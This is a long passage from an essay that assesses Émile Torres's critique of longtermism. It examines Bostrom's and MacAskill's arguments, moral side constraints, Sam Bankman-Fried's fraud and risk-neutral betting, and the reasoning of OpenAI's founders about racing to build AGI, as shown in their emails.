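In the Current Affairs version, Torres puts Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill at the buttons and reduces the number of people in danger to a million. Greaves and MacAskill had calculated that if 10¹⁴ people will live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). Torres concludes that they would have to flip a coin, because the two options would be equally valuable.

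Bostrom's assumptions do imply that reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth far more than a billion lives. But Torres needs three more premises to conclude from this that longtermism excuses harm.

The easiest assumption to miss is that the billion deaths have no side effects. Killing an eighth of humanity would wreck governments and economies everywhere, and the risk of extinction could hardly stay the same to twenty decimal places. If the deaths made extinction even slightly more likely, as Bostrom had acknowledged they might, his altruist should push the rescue button.

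Torres also assumes that morality requires people to do whatever produces the most good, whereas Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. Torres describes the choice as sacrificing people, but someone who pushes the risk button lets a billion people die rather than killing them. Many moral theories treat that difference as very important. We wouldn't normally say that a doctor who treated one patient had killed another who died across town.

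The thought experiment still has some use. If we assume there are no side effects, someone who always maximizes expected value would have to let a billion people die for a change in probability too small to detect. Most people will find that appalling, and may reasonably take it as a sign that something is wrong with maximizing expected value when the probabilities are so small. It is much weaker evidence that longtermists would kill anyone.

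### Paradise, apocalypse and the chosen

Torres calls longtermism a secular religion. Its paradise is the future that Bostrom described in "Letter from Utopia" and Ord called "vast and glorious", and its apocalypse is an existential catastrophe. Salvation would come from a friendly superintelligence, which would remove most other dangers. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds existential-risk research, has said that if people get AI right, all the other risks look much more manageable. Its believers have a special task because they are among the few who understand what is at stake.

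In Population Balance's *Highway to Hell*, Torres also argues that as Christianity declined in the early twentieth century, people developed transhumanism explicitly to replace it, promising heaven on Earth through science. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group longtermism with six related movements under the label TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and becoming posthuman, singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and rationalists try to reason better. Mindplex, a technology magazine, quotes Torres as saying that a "techno-utopian" vision of radical abundance, immortality and the colonization of the universe is central to all seven.

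The label is useful for tracing who influenced whom. Bostrom, for instance, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before he wrote about existential risk. The label is much less useful for working out what a particular person believes, since it covers both an effective altruist who gives everything to malaria charities and someone who hopes to upload his mind to a computer. People given the label also disagree fiercely about whether anyone should build superhuman AI, which would be surprising if they shared a faith in that AI as their saviour.

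Longtermism could resemble a religion and still be true. Many campaigns warn of a catastrophe, describe a better world and tell their supporters that they must act before it's too late. Torres does much of this when writing about climate change, and is right to, because good evidence supports the warnings. We also can't judge how likely an engineered pandemic is from the history of transhumanism.

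The comparison does suggest that people who think the salvation of the species depends on them might treat a critic as a threat to everyone. Torres reports several cases of this. After Torres published a short critique, three colleagues backed out of collaborations under pressure from longtermists. Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, criticised an idea in the movement's Facebook group. Within an hour somebody had deleted the post, and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism phoned to tell him not to question the movement. The philosopher Simon Knutsson said he became concerned about his safety after criticising Bostrom.

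These are people's own accounts, and Torres says there are several dozen more. Balwit, by contrast, says that longtermists invite critics to speak at prominent events and constantly criticise each other. Both may be right if the movement welcomes critics who accept its basic assumptions but makes life hard for those who don't, which is what Torres thinks. But Michael Plant's review, which a longtermist foundation partly funded, attacked those assumptions directly, so there is at least one clear exception.

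### Would a side constraint hold?

The usual reply to Torres is that longtermists accept moral limits on their actions. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that naive calculations justifying harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. Greaves and MacAskill argue in their paper on strong longtermism that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious side constraint rules it out. Because of that last condition, the argument doesn't support killing or stealing to help the future. They think ordinary choices about donations and careers meet all three conditions.

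She gets no clear prohibition from Greaves and MacAskill's argument either, because it doesn't apply when a constraint conflicts with an enormous benefit. These are the conflicts that worry Torres.

In the Aeon essay, Torres quotes a good test case from the mathematician Olle Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who he is or where to find him. The president must decide whether to kill everyone in Germany to stop him.

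On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves ten billion lives in expectation, over a hundred times the population of Germany. If the president counts only the eight billion people now alive, removing that risk saves 8,000. The expected number saved therefore exceeds Germany's population only if future people are counted, as Torres alleges.

Longtermists can reply that the calculation is naive. A nuclear attack on Germany might start a world war, and it would destroy the trust countries need to control dangerous technology. The attack could easily raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Balwit makes a more general version of this reply, saying that if longtermism seems to recommend something that would damage the long-term future, the critic is probably using an oversimplified version of it. This reply will be correct in nearly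 every real case. But the Germans are safe only as long as the president calculates correctly, and a frightened president might not.

A side constraint is supposed to protect them even if he gets the sums wrong. Whether it does depends on the kind of constraint. An absolute ban on killing innocent people would protect them, but few people accept one, because it would forbid killing one innocent person even if everybody else would otherwise die. A more common view is that constraints give way once enough is at stake.

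Suppose side constraints can be overridden to save a million lives. If the president counts expected lives, then an action that could save 10¹⁶ people meets that threshold as soon as it has a one-in-ten-billion chance of working. Such a constraint would almost never stop a longtermist. If the threshold counts only lives that will very probably be lost unless he acts, the attack on Germany remains forbidden. The defence therefore works only if constraints ignore small probabilities of vast benefits, even though strong longtermists often rely on small probabilities when deciding where to give money. These positions are consistent, because a person can gamble with her own donation on odds that she would never accept as a reason to kill someone. But longtermists who rely on side constraints should say that their constraints work this way.

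Balwit also says that moral uncertainty, or not knowing which ethical theory is correct, should lead longtermists to avoid extreme actions that only one theory recommends. This is sensible, but whether it works depends on how they weigh the theories. If they weigh each theory by how much would be at stake if it were true, a theory that counts 10¹⁶ lives can outweigh all the others, even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

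Bostrom did describe a case in which a constraint should give way. In the 2002 paper, he imagined that a laboratory had developed machines that could copy themselves and destroy the biosphere, and that some countries refused to control them. If persuasion failed and catastrophe was otherwise highly probable, he wrote that the prohibition on violating those countries' sovereignty "is overridden". He wanted no more force used than necessary and suggested compensating the people of the offending countries.

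Torres is right that Bostrom defended pre-emptive violence, but Bostrom's conditions would exclude Häggström's attack on Germany, and they don't depend on future people at all. If eight billion people will probably die unless somebody destroys a laboratory, most non-longtermists would probably agree to destroy it. However, Bostrom leaves a worrying amount of discretion to whoever makes the decision. He says that respect for sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to counter a major existential risk, without saying how probable the disaster must be. He also thinks that a country's mere decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation counts as aggression. Someone who already believes that she is humanity's last defence will find it easy to conclude that catastrophe is highly probable. In such a case the self-importance charge makes the license charge worse, because Bostrom's conditions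 rely on the judgement of the person applying them.

Balwit's last defence appeals to longtermists' character. She points out that many donate regularly or avoid meat for animals' sake, and thinks they are "unusually careful not to cause harm". She wrote this before Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light. Torres complained that she was defending her boss. This matters more when she vouches for her colleagues than when she corrects a quotation, which anyone can check against the original.

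### Neglect breaks no rule

Side constraints limit what people may do to others but don't require anyone to help. A billionaire who gives nothing to the poor, because he thinks AI is more important, hasn't killed or defrauded anybody. So even a perfect constraint against harm wouldn't answer the half of the license charge that concerns failing to help.

Torres's main example of neglect is climate change. In 2020 Tallinn told an interviewer that climate change wouldn't be an existential risk unless it ran out of control. Ord put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for superintelligent AI. Torres fears that rich people take this as permission to stop caring, and that they needn't feel guilty because longtermism implies that they are morally better for concentrating on bigger things.

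Balwit replies that declining to call something an existential risk doesn't mean dismissing it, any more than calling one crime a murder and another a genocide means being fine with murder. By her figures, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to work on climate change, and governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions. Longtermist causes were getting about $200 million a year. Longtermists ask where an extra dollar would do the most good, and she thinks almost all of them would want society as a whole to spend much more on the climate.

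This is a good answer for a small movement. People who give to cancer research can't be blamed for neglecting heart disease, and both causes could draw on money now spent on things like ice cream, which comes to about $60 billion a year worldwide. The answer would be less convincing if longtermists controlled most of the money, and it depends on other people continuing to fund what longtermists leave out.

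In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal. He reasoned that richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so the benefits spread further. Torres linked this view to white supremacy, meaning a system that puts white people's interests first.

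Balwit considers Torres's use of three sentences from Beckstead's 198-page thesis particularly egregious. Beckstead thinks lives in rich and poor countries have the same value in themselves, and that other things are not equal, because donations go much further in poor countries. While writing the thesis, he earned about $20,000 a year and gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. Torres replied that Beckstead's generosity was admirable but not a defense of the theory.

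Beckstead's conduct makes it unfair to suggest that he wanted to abandon the poor. But Torres has a point about the theory that Balwit doesn't fully answer. If saving a life costs a hundred times less in a poor country, spending the money there does more good only as long as the long-run effects of saving a life in each place differ by less than a factor of a hundred. Longtermists routinely deal in much larger factors. A side constraint can't help, because choosing whom to rescue doesn't violate one. To rule out Beckstead's conclusion in principle, a longtermist would need some further commitment to fairness, or would have to admit that nobody can predict the long-run effects of saving one person rather than another. Probably nobody can, but that also casts doubt on many other longtermist calculations.

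### From the philosophy to the movement

Since 2021 Torres has broadened the attack to include effective altruism itself, as in *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), a Current Affairs interview with the magazine's editor. In December 2025 Torres published a long essay arguing that the movement has the features of a cult, and in September 2026 returned to the theme because Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. Torres regards Anthropic as essentially an effective altruist organisation and expects the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars.

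Torres's evidence has changed along with the target. The 2021 essays were mostly about what longtermist ideas might lead somebody to do, while the newer ones are more about what effective altruists have done. Besides Bankman-Fried's fraud, Torres describes how MacAskill talked on television about giving away half his income while promoting *What We Owe the Future*. A whistleblower cited by Torres said the book had a promotional budget of up to $10 million and that one of several publicity firms was charging $12,000 a month. MacAskill celebrated the book's release at a restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head. The umbrella organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism also bought an $18.5 million country estate in Oxfordshire for events. Torres calls the purchase secret, although *The New Yorker* had mentioned the estate in a profile of MacAskill in August 2022, months before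 most effective altruists heard of it.

At $4,000 per life, $10 million would buy enough mosquito nets to save 2,500 people, and the price of the estate would save about 4,600. The real cost of the estate was lower, since its owners could sell it again. An ordinary charity would struggle to defend spending like this, but a longtermist can easily argue that a book or a conference does far more good than the nets if it persuades even a few talented people to work on protecting billions of future lives. *The New Yorker* summarized the reasoning similarly, saying that spending thousands of dollars on recruitment could be justified if it produced another Bankman-Fried.

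This is good evidence for the arithmetic charge, because such reasoning could justify almost any sum. But it doesn't show that the reasoning came before the decision to spend. Charities with no interest in the far future also hire publicists and hold conferences in beautiful places, and people who suddenly come into a lot of money often find reasons to spend it on themselves.

Torres also objects to "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate more. MacAskill had argued that this could be worthwhile even at "immoral organizations". Defending such work comes closer to excusing harm than defending an expensive dinner does, but the same argument applies if the donations buy malaria nets, so longtermism can't be solely to blame for it. Of the conduct on Torres's list, only Bankman-Fried's fraud did serious and proven harm to large numbers of people. How far the fraud supports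 the charge that longtermism excuses harm depends on why he committed it.

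## Sam Bankman-Fried and betting everything for a larger good

Sam Bankman-Fried stole more than $8 billion from the customers of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran. 80,000 Hours had introduced him to its listeners as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Ten months before the theft came to light, he told an interviewer that he would gamble the whole world on slightly favourable odds. He is an unusually strong example for critics of longtermism, but his utilitarianism, his extreme ambition and the usual temptations of controlling other people's money could also help explain his conduct.

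### The donor and the fraud

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, in 2012 and suggested that he earn to give. Bankman-Fried worked for the trading firm Jane Street, then founded his own firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other matters affecting the long-term future. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. By September the fund's website listed about $160 million in grants.

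MacAskill also recommended Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk. In March 2022, when Musk was thinking of buying Twitter, MacAskill suggested that Musk and Bankman-Fried might buy it together. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill said he did, describing him as "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". The messages became public in the lawsuit over Musk's purchase.

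By then the fraud was well under way. Bankman-Fried promised customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from its own money. But he had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*). He spent the money on investments, property, donations to politicians in both parties and repaying Alameda's loans. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

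A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. Kaplan denied him a new trial in April 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week and, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), has since taken his case to the Supreme Court.

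### Why an altruist might gamble more

Most people get less out of each extra million dollars than out of the one before. The first might buy a house, while the hundredth would hardly change anything. So someone with $100 million who wants it for herself would be foolish to bet it all on a coin flip that pays $210 million or nothing.

An altruist may see the same bet differently. If a life costs $4,000 to save, every million dollars saves 250 lives, whether it is her first million or her hundredth. The coin flip is worth $105 million on average, so taking it saves an expected 1,250 extra lives. Economists call someone risk-neutral if she cares only about the average result.

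In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, adding that he felt very strongly about it. He also recognized a consequence of this view, predicting on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful and "maybe least successful".

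The reasoning works well for a small donor but badly for a very large one, who funds the best projects first and then has to look for others. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year being spent extremely well, but that effective altruists needed to come up with more ways to spend money before they could use all that was coming. Charities also hire people and make plans based on a big donor's promises, so losing the money hurts them more than receiving the same amount again would help them. Bankman-Fried therefore had some of the weakest reasons of any longtermist donor to be risk-neutral.

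### Double or nothing with the Earth

Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Each round raises the expected value by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so a risk-neutral player has reason to play. If she wins, she faces the same odds and has the same reason to play again.

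| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths left if she wins every round | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.00 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840. Playing a single round isn't fanatical, since 51% is a decent chance, but playing enough rounds in a row is. The rule also provides no good way to decide when to stop. Any plan to quit after a certain number of rounds has a lower expected value than a plan to play one more, yet someone who never quits is certain to lose everything.

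Cowen asked whether he had just used the St. Petersburg paradox to lead Bankman-Fried into nonexistence. The paradox is an old puzzle about a game that usually pays very little but has an infinite expected payout. "Not necessarily," Bankman-Fried said, adding that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

Bankman-Fried wondered how anyone could know that the offer was genuine. He also wanted to be sure that the two Earths would be in universes that never interacted, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, making the offer worth less than it seemed. This second concern is a good one and reflects longtermist thinking, but Cowen told him to set it aside.

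Bostrom's maxipok rule would tell a player to refuse even the first round. Ord's one-in-six estimate of this century's risk leaves an 83% chance of getting through. If a second Earth faced the same risk independently, playing once would cut the chance that at least one Earth gets through to about 50%. Bankman-Fried's answer came from risk-neutral utilitarianism, and it goes against the advice longtermists most often give, which is to avoid catastrophes that nobody can undo. (Bostrom did derive that advice from expected value, but for a world in which nobody is handing out spare Earths.)

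### Caroline Ellison's testimony

The bet came up again at the trial. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend on and off, testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral". According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails as long as heads made it more than twice as good. It had to be more than twice as good because, at exactly twice, a risk-neutral person wouldn't care whether to flip the coin.

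Her evidence about rules bears more directly on theft. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’* reports her saying that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian who believed that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" under utilitarianism "didn't work". She said the only moral rule that mattered to him was to do whatever maximized utility. Katersky (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*, reports that she thought this had made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time". She said that when she started at Alameda, she wouldn't have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets.

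That is rare evidence about the same person before and after an idea influenced her, but it has weaknesses. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried's philosophy for her own conduct. He was also her boss, and she deferred to him on every major decision, which could corrupt someone even without utilitarianism. But she didn't invent his attitude to risk, because he had himself explained it to Cowen.

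Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States. Perhaps eight or ten people will hold that office in the next half-century, so the estimate is extravagant for somebody who has never run for anything, even for a famous billionaire who has given politicians more than $93 million (Fortune, 2024). Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* describes similarly large ambitions. Bankman-Fried told Lewis that he would sell FTX for $150 billion, then added that he had a use for "infinity dollars", because he planned to address nuclear war, deadly pandemics, hostile AI and the assault on American democracy.

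### Mathematics as a plea for mercy

At the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, tried to use this way of thinking in his client's defense. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), he told the court that Bankman-Fried "makes decisions with math in his head" and without malice in his heart. The prosecutor Nicolas Roos called it a nice line, but said it meant Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the math justified it.

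Kaplan agreed with Roos and said the coin flip was "a leitmotif" of his judgement of the entire case, which helped persuade him to impose a sentence long enough to stop Bankman-Fried from committing more crimes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as "betting on expected value" in business, weighing the risk of getting caught against the probability of large gains.

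A thief with no interest in philosophy can weigh those two things just as well. Kaplan remarked that expected value could as easily be called cost-benefit analysis. An altruist's version differs only in what she counts as a benefit, and Kaplan didn't believe Bankman-Fried was acting as one. He thought Bankman-Fried wanted enormous political influence.

The courts also considered whether a winning bet excuses the person who placed it. Alameda had put $500 million into Anthropic. The cryptocurrency critic Molly White wrote in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that this stake was worth an estimated $1.4 billion by the time of the sentencing. Selling it later helped to repay FTX's customers. Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a discount on his sentence. The appeals court held that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers as soon as he moved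 their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

Risk neutrality can't account for that, because it concerns how much risk to accept and leaves open whose money a person may risk. An altruist who stakes her own fortune and loses has wronged nobody, except perhaps the charities that were counting on her. Bankman-Fried staked the savings of people who had never agreed to the bet, and to do that he also had to dismiss the rule against stealing.

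### Longtermism, utilitarianism, ambition or greed

Utilitarianism could have supplied that step without longtermism. At $4,000 a life, the $8 billion that customers lost would save two million people from malaria, if charities could spend that much at that price. A utilitarian who ignores the rules against stealing therefore has an excuse for taking the money even if she has never thought about the far future. Bankman-Fried also came to utilitarianism early. Cowen described him arguing about trolley problems at fourteen with his mother, a Stanford law professor well known for judging actions by their consequences.

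Longtermism's larger effect was probably to remove any limit on how much money Bankman-Fried could use. Someone who buys mosquito nets will eventually run out of people who need them, but someone trying to prevent every threat to civilisation can always use another billion. This is part of the arithmetic charge, and "infinity dollars" summarises it fairly.

Bankman-Fried's use of customers' money fits longtermism poorly. Prosecutors dated the scheme from 2019, whereas the Future Fund opened in 2022. Ellison told the court that Alameda was already trading with customers' money in 2020, and that Bankman-Fried later had her use about $1 billion of it to buy back another company's stake in FTX. The Future Fund's $160 million in grants came to 2% of what customers lost. He may still have intended to give more, since people who earn to give get rich first. But someone who wanted only power and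 a bigger company would have spent the money in much the same way.

There is also evidence that Bankman-Fried didn't think very carefully about the risks he took. In 2021 he asked Ellison what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into start-ups. White reports in *The FTX trial, day five* that she concluded Alameda would then find it almost impossible to repay its loans if lenders called them all in at once, and that she believed it would have to use customers' money. He went ahead with the investments. He may have weighed the probabilities and payoffs and still liked the odds, but MacAskill came to doubt that sort of explanation. In 2024 he told the podcaster Sam Harris that the fraud didn't look like the result of a calculation, and pointed to Eugene Soltes's interviews with white-collar criminals, few of whom had weighed costs and benefits before breaking the law.

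Critics disagree about this as well. Philanthropy Daily blames "utilitarian logic" for the way Bankman-Fried put customers' money into risky start-ups. The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur* calls him a conman who faked his ability. If he was a conman, the philosophy was part of the con and can't have caused it. After the collapse, according to Futurism, Bankman-Fried said the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", which lends this view some support. But he was a practised liar, so that statement may also have been false.

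There is fairly good evidence that a crude kind of utilitarianism weakened Bankman-Fried's and Ellison's respect for rules. The evidence of ambition is at least as good, and ambition is enough to explain most large frauds. The case that longtermism made the difference is thin, because we would have to believe that he would have left the money alone if he had cared only about people alive today. Longtermists did help him, though, because their admiration made him look trustworthy, whatever he privately believed.

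### Rules for people who make mistakes

Defenders reply that Bankman-Fried reasoned badly even by utilitarian standards. Someone who knows her judgement is unreliable should follow ordinary rules against lying and stealing, because she will do more good that way than by deciding each case on its merits.

The argument is easy to put into numbers. A founder is 95% sure that he can take $1 billion of his customers' money, earn $200 million for charity and return the billion before anyone notices. If he is wrong, the whole billion is gone. Counting a dollar lost by customers the same as a dollar gained by charity, he expects to come out ahead:

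0.95 × $200 million − 0.05 × $1 billion = a gain of $140 million.

But founders who feel that sure of themselves may be right only 70% of the time, in which case the sum is

0.70 × $200 million − 0.30 × $1 billion = a loss of $160 million.

He can't tell by introspection which kind of founder he is. He also stands to gain from the theft, which is a reason to trust his own confidence less. The calculation also leaves out the damage a scandal does to the causes he supports.

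Bankman-Fried applied this way of thinking to his own diet. He told Cowen that he had spent six months trying to become a vegetarian by deciding afresh each day, but kept ending up with a steak and cheese sandwich. Then one evening he told a friend that he was a vegetarian, although he had eaten a burger that day, and he never ate meat again. He saw no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happily, but he followed a blanket rule because judging every case was too much for him.

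Leading longtermists had recommended rules of this kind before the collapse. Ord told readers in 2020 that high stakes never justified giving up their integrity, and MacAskill warned in August 2022 against naive calculations that justify harm. In September 2022 Karnofsky published an essay arguing that maximizing is perilous, and that effective altruists do well mostly because they don't maximize fully. When FTX fell, MacAskill pointed to such passages. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, then Bankman-Fried hadn't listened and must have thought himself above such considerations. MacAskill added that he would be ashamed if goodwill towards effective altruism had helped to hide a fraud.

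Critics answer that the warnings didn't bind anyone. A reader who accepts them only because rule-breaking usually turns out badly can decide that his own case is unusual, and according to Ellison, Bankman-Fried had considered the utilitarian arguments for rules and rejected them. Vast stakes make it easier to justify an exception. In the example, the founder stood to gain a fifth of what he might lose, so he needed to be right five times out of six. If he thinks the good he could do for the far future is worth a hundred times the loss, he needs to be right only about once in a hundred. Defenders can rightly say that a scandal might also set back the far future. But then the possible gain and the possible loss are both enormous, and the founder is again relying on the judgement he was supposed to distrust.

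Blaming writers because a reader ignored them is a little unfair. MacAskill has a harder time answering the complaint that he and his colleagues had a chance to enforce the rules themselves. TIME reported in March 2023 that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Alameda began warning leading effective altruists about his conduct in 2018. They called him dishonest and careless with money, but didn't accuse him of the later fraud. MacAskill vouched for him to Musk anyway, and 80,000 Hours presented him as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career until it withdrew the endorsement six days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

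Someone who takes his own fallibility seriously would naturally give other people the power to stop him, for example through independent directors or auditors who look at everything. Ellison testified that when she worried in 2020 about auditors discovering that Alameda was using customers' money, Bankman-Fried told her they weren't going to look at that. He also told Cowen that a company should settle disagreements by having one person make the final call, and that everybody should know who that person is.

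## AI company founders who believe the outcome depends on them

In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued about who should control the company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned their co-founder Elon Musk that his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. They had started OpenAI less than two years earlier, largely because they feared that someone at Google would gain that control.

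Several people who run AI companies say the technology could kill everyone or let somebody rule the world. They build it anyway, partly because they expect others to build it less carefully. Critics see this as the most consequential example of people gaining an inflated sense of their own importance from believing the stakes are vast. But someone can fear for the eight billion people now alive without considering the far future, so it isn't obvious how much longtermism has to do with it.

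### Better us than them

The founders' reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. How they build it will decide whether the result is wonderful or catastrophic.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be in front.
4. So we should try to be in front.

The second claim is about the period we live in, and the evidence for it has improved a good deal since MacAskill doubted it in 2019. The charge of self-importance applies to the third, in which the founders compare themselves with their rivals. They know their own good intentions much better than they know anyone else's, and they stand to gain money and power if they decide in their own favour.

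The conclusion needs another premise, which is that joining the race doesn't make it more dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if a careful new company stays out. If it joins, it has a 20% chance of being the one in front, and in that case it would halve the danger. The overall risk is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%.

Joining cuts the risk by one percentage point. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that raises the danger by a fifth, whoever is in front, the sum becomes

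0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6% = 10.8%,

and the company has made things worse, even though it really is twice as careful as its rivals. With these figures, joining does more harm than good if it makes the race more than about 11% more dangerous.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Saving that many with mosquito nets would cost $320 billion, so people can feel that the stakes outweigh almost everything else without counting 10²⁴ future people. Counting them also doesn't help anyone decide whether to join, because it multiplies the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same factor.

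Bostrom's reasoning favours patience in developing AI if future people count, but can favour haste if only people alive now do. By that reasoning, a longtermist founder should be more patient than one who is trying to save his own generation.

Another problem arises when several groups reason this way independently. Suppose ten groups are considering starting a company, it would be a mistake for any of them to do so, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 65%, and it will tend to be the group with the highest opinion of itself.

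### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from OpenAI's founders that became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and in OpenAI's blog posts about the dispute. The messages are unusually good evidence of their beliefs, because the founders were mostly writing to each other rather than to the public.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he proposed that he and Musk govern it with three other wealthy technologists, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He wrote that the technology would be used for the good of the world, and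 that "the 5 of us would decide" what that required when it wasn't obvious.

Altman took it for granted that these five would decide better than Google. Musk came closer to giving a reason in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind, the Google laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, was causing him "extreme mental stress" with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A reader of the archive asked what the founders knew about Hassabis that made them fear a dictatorship. Another reader offered the weak evidence that Hassabis was a champion at Diplomacy, a board game people win by betraying their allies.

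By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided that a non-profit couldn't raise enough money and were negotiating over a company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have clear control at first. He said his control would soon shrink as the board grew, perhaps to sixteen people "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this struggle as central to the later court case.

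On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that if the project succeeded, their negotiation would turn out to have been the "highest stakes conversation the world has seen". Taken alone, that sentence supports the charge of self-importance. But they also wrote that they had been careless about who would control AGI, because seriously considering their own success had seemed "so hubristic". Once they took their possible importance seriously, they asked for limits on it, telling Musk that if they were worried about Hassabis becoming a dictator, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become one.

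They also asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of getting rich in two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

In the public parts of these messages, nobody mentions how many people might live in the distant future. The founders worry about Google, dictatorship and extinction. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018, which would be true even if no further generations were coming. Bostrom probably influenced them. One reader of the archive says that Musk and Altman had both read his book *Superintelligence* and met him by the end of 2015. But they seem to have adopted his concern about the danger without his estimates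 of future population.

The emails give better support to the license charge, because they show the founders' commitments weakening once they believed they had to lead. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out warned Musk that publishing everything could increase the danger. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruiting people. Two years later Brockman called "the moral high ground" their biggest tool, and his first suggestion for keeping it was to try their best to remain a non-profit. A little over a year later, Altman sent Musk a draft announcing a new company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The draft explained that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars and hadn't been able to raise them as a non-profit.

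Each change was sensible if OpenAI had to be in front. OpenAI's charter, which Altman showed Musk in April 2018, said it had to be, because policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". But the charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. People who want the most careful group to win, whichever group that is, should make that promise. Its weakness is that OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help.

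### Anthropic's reasons for building

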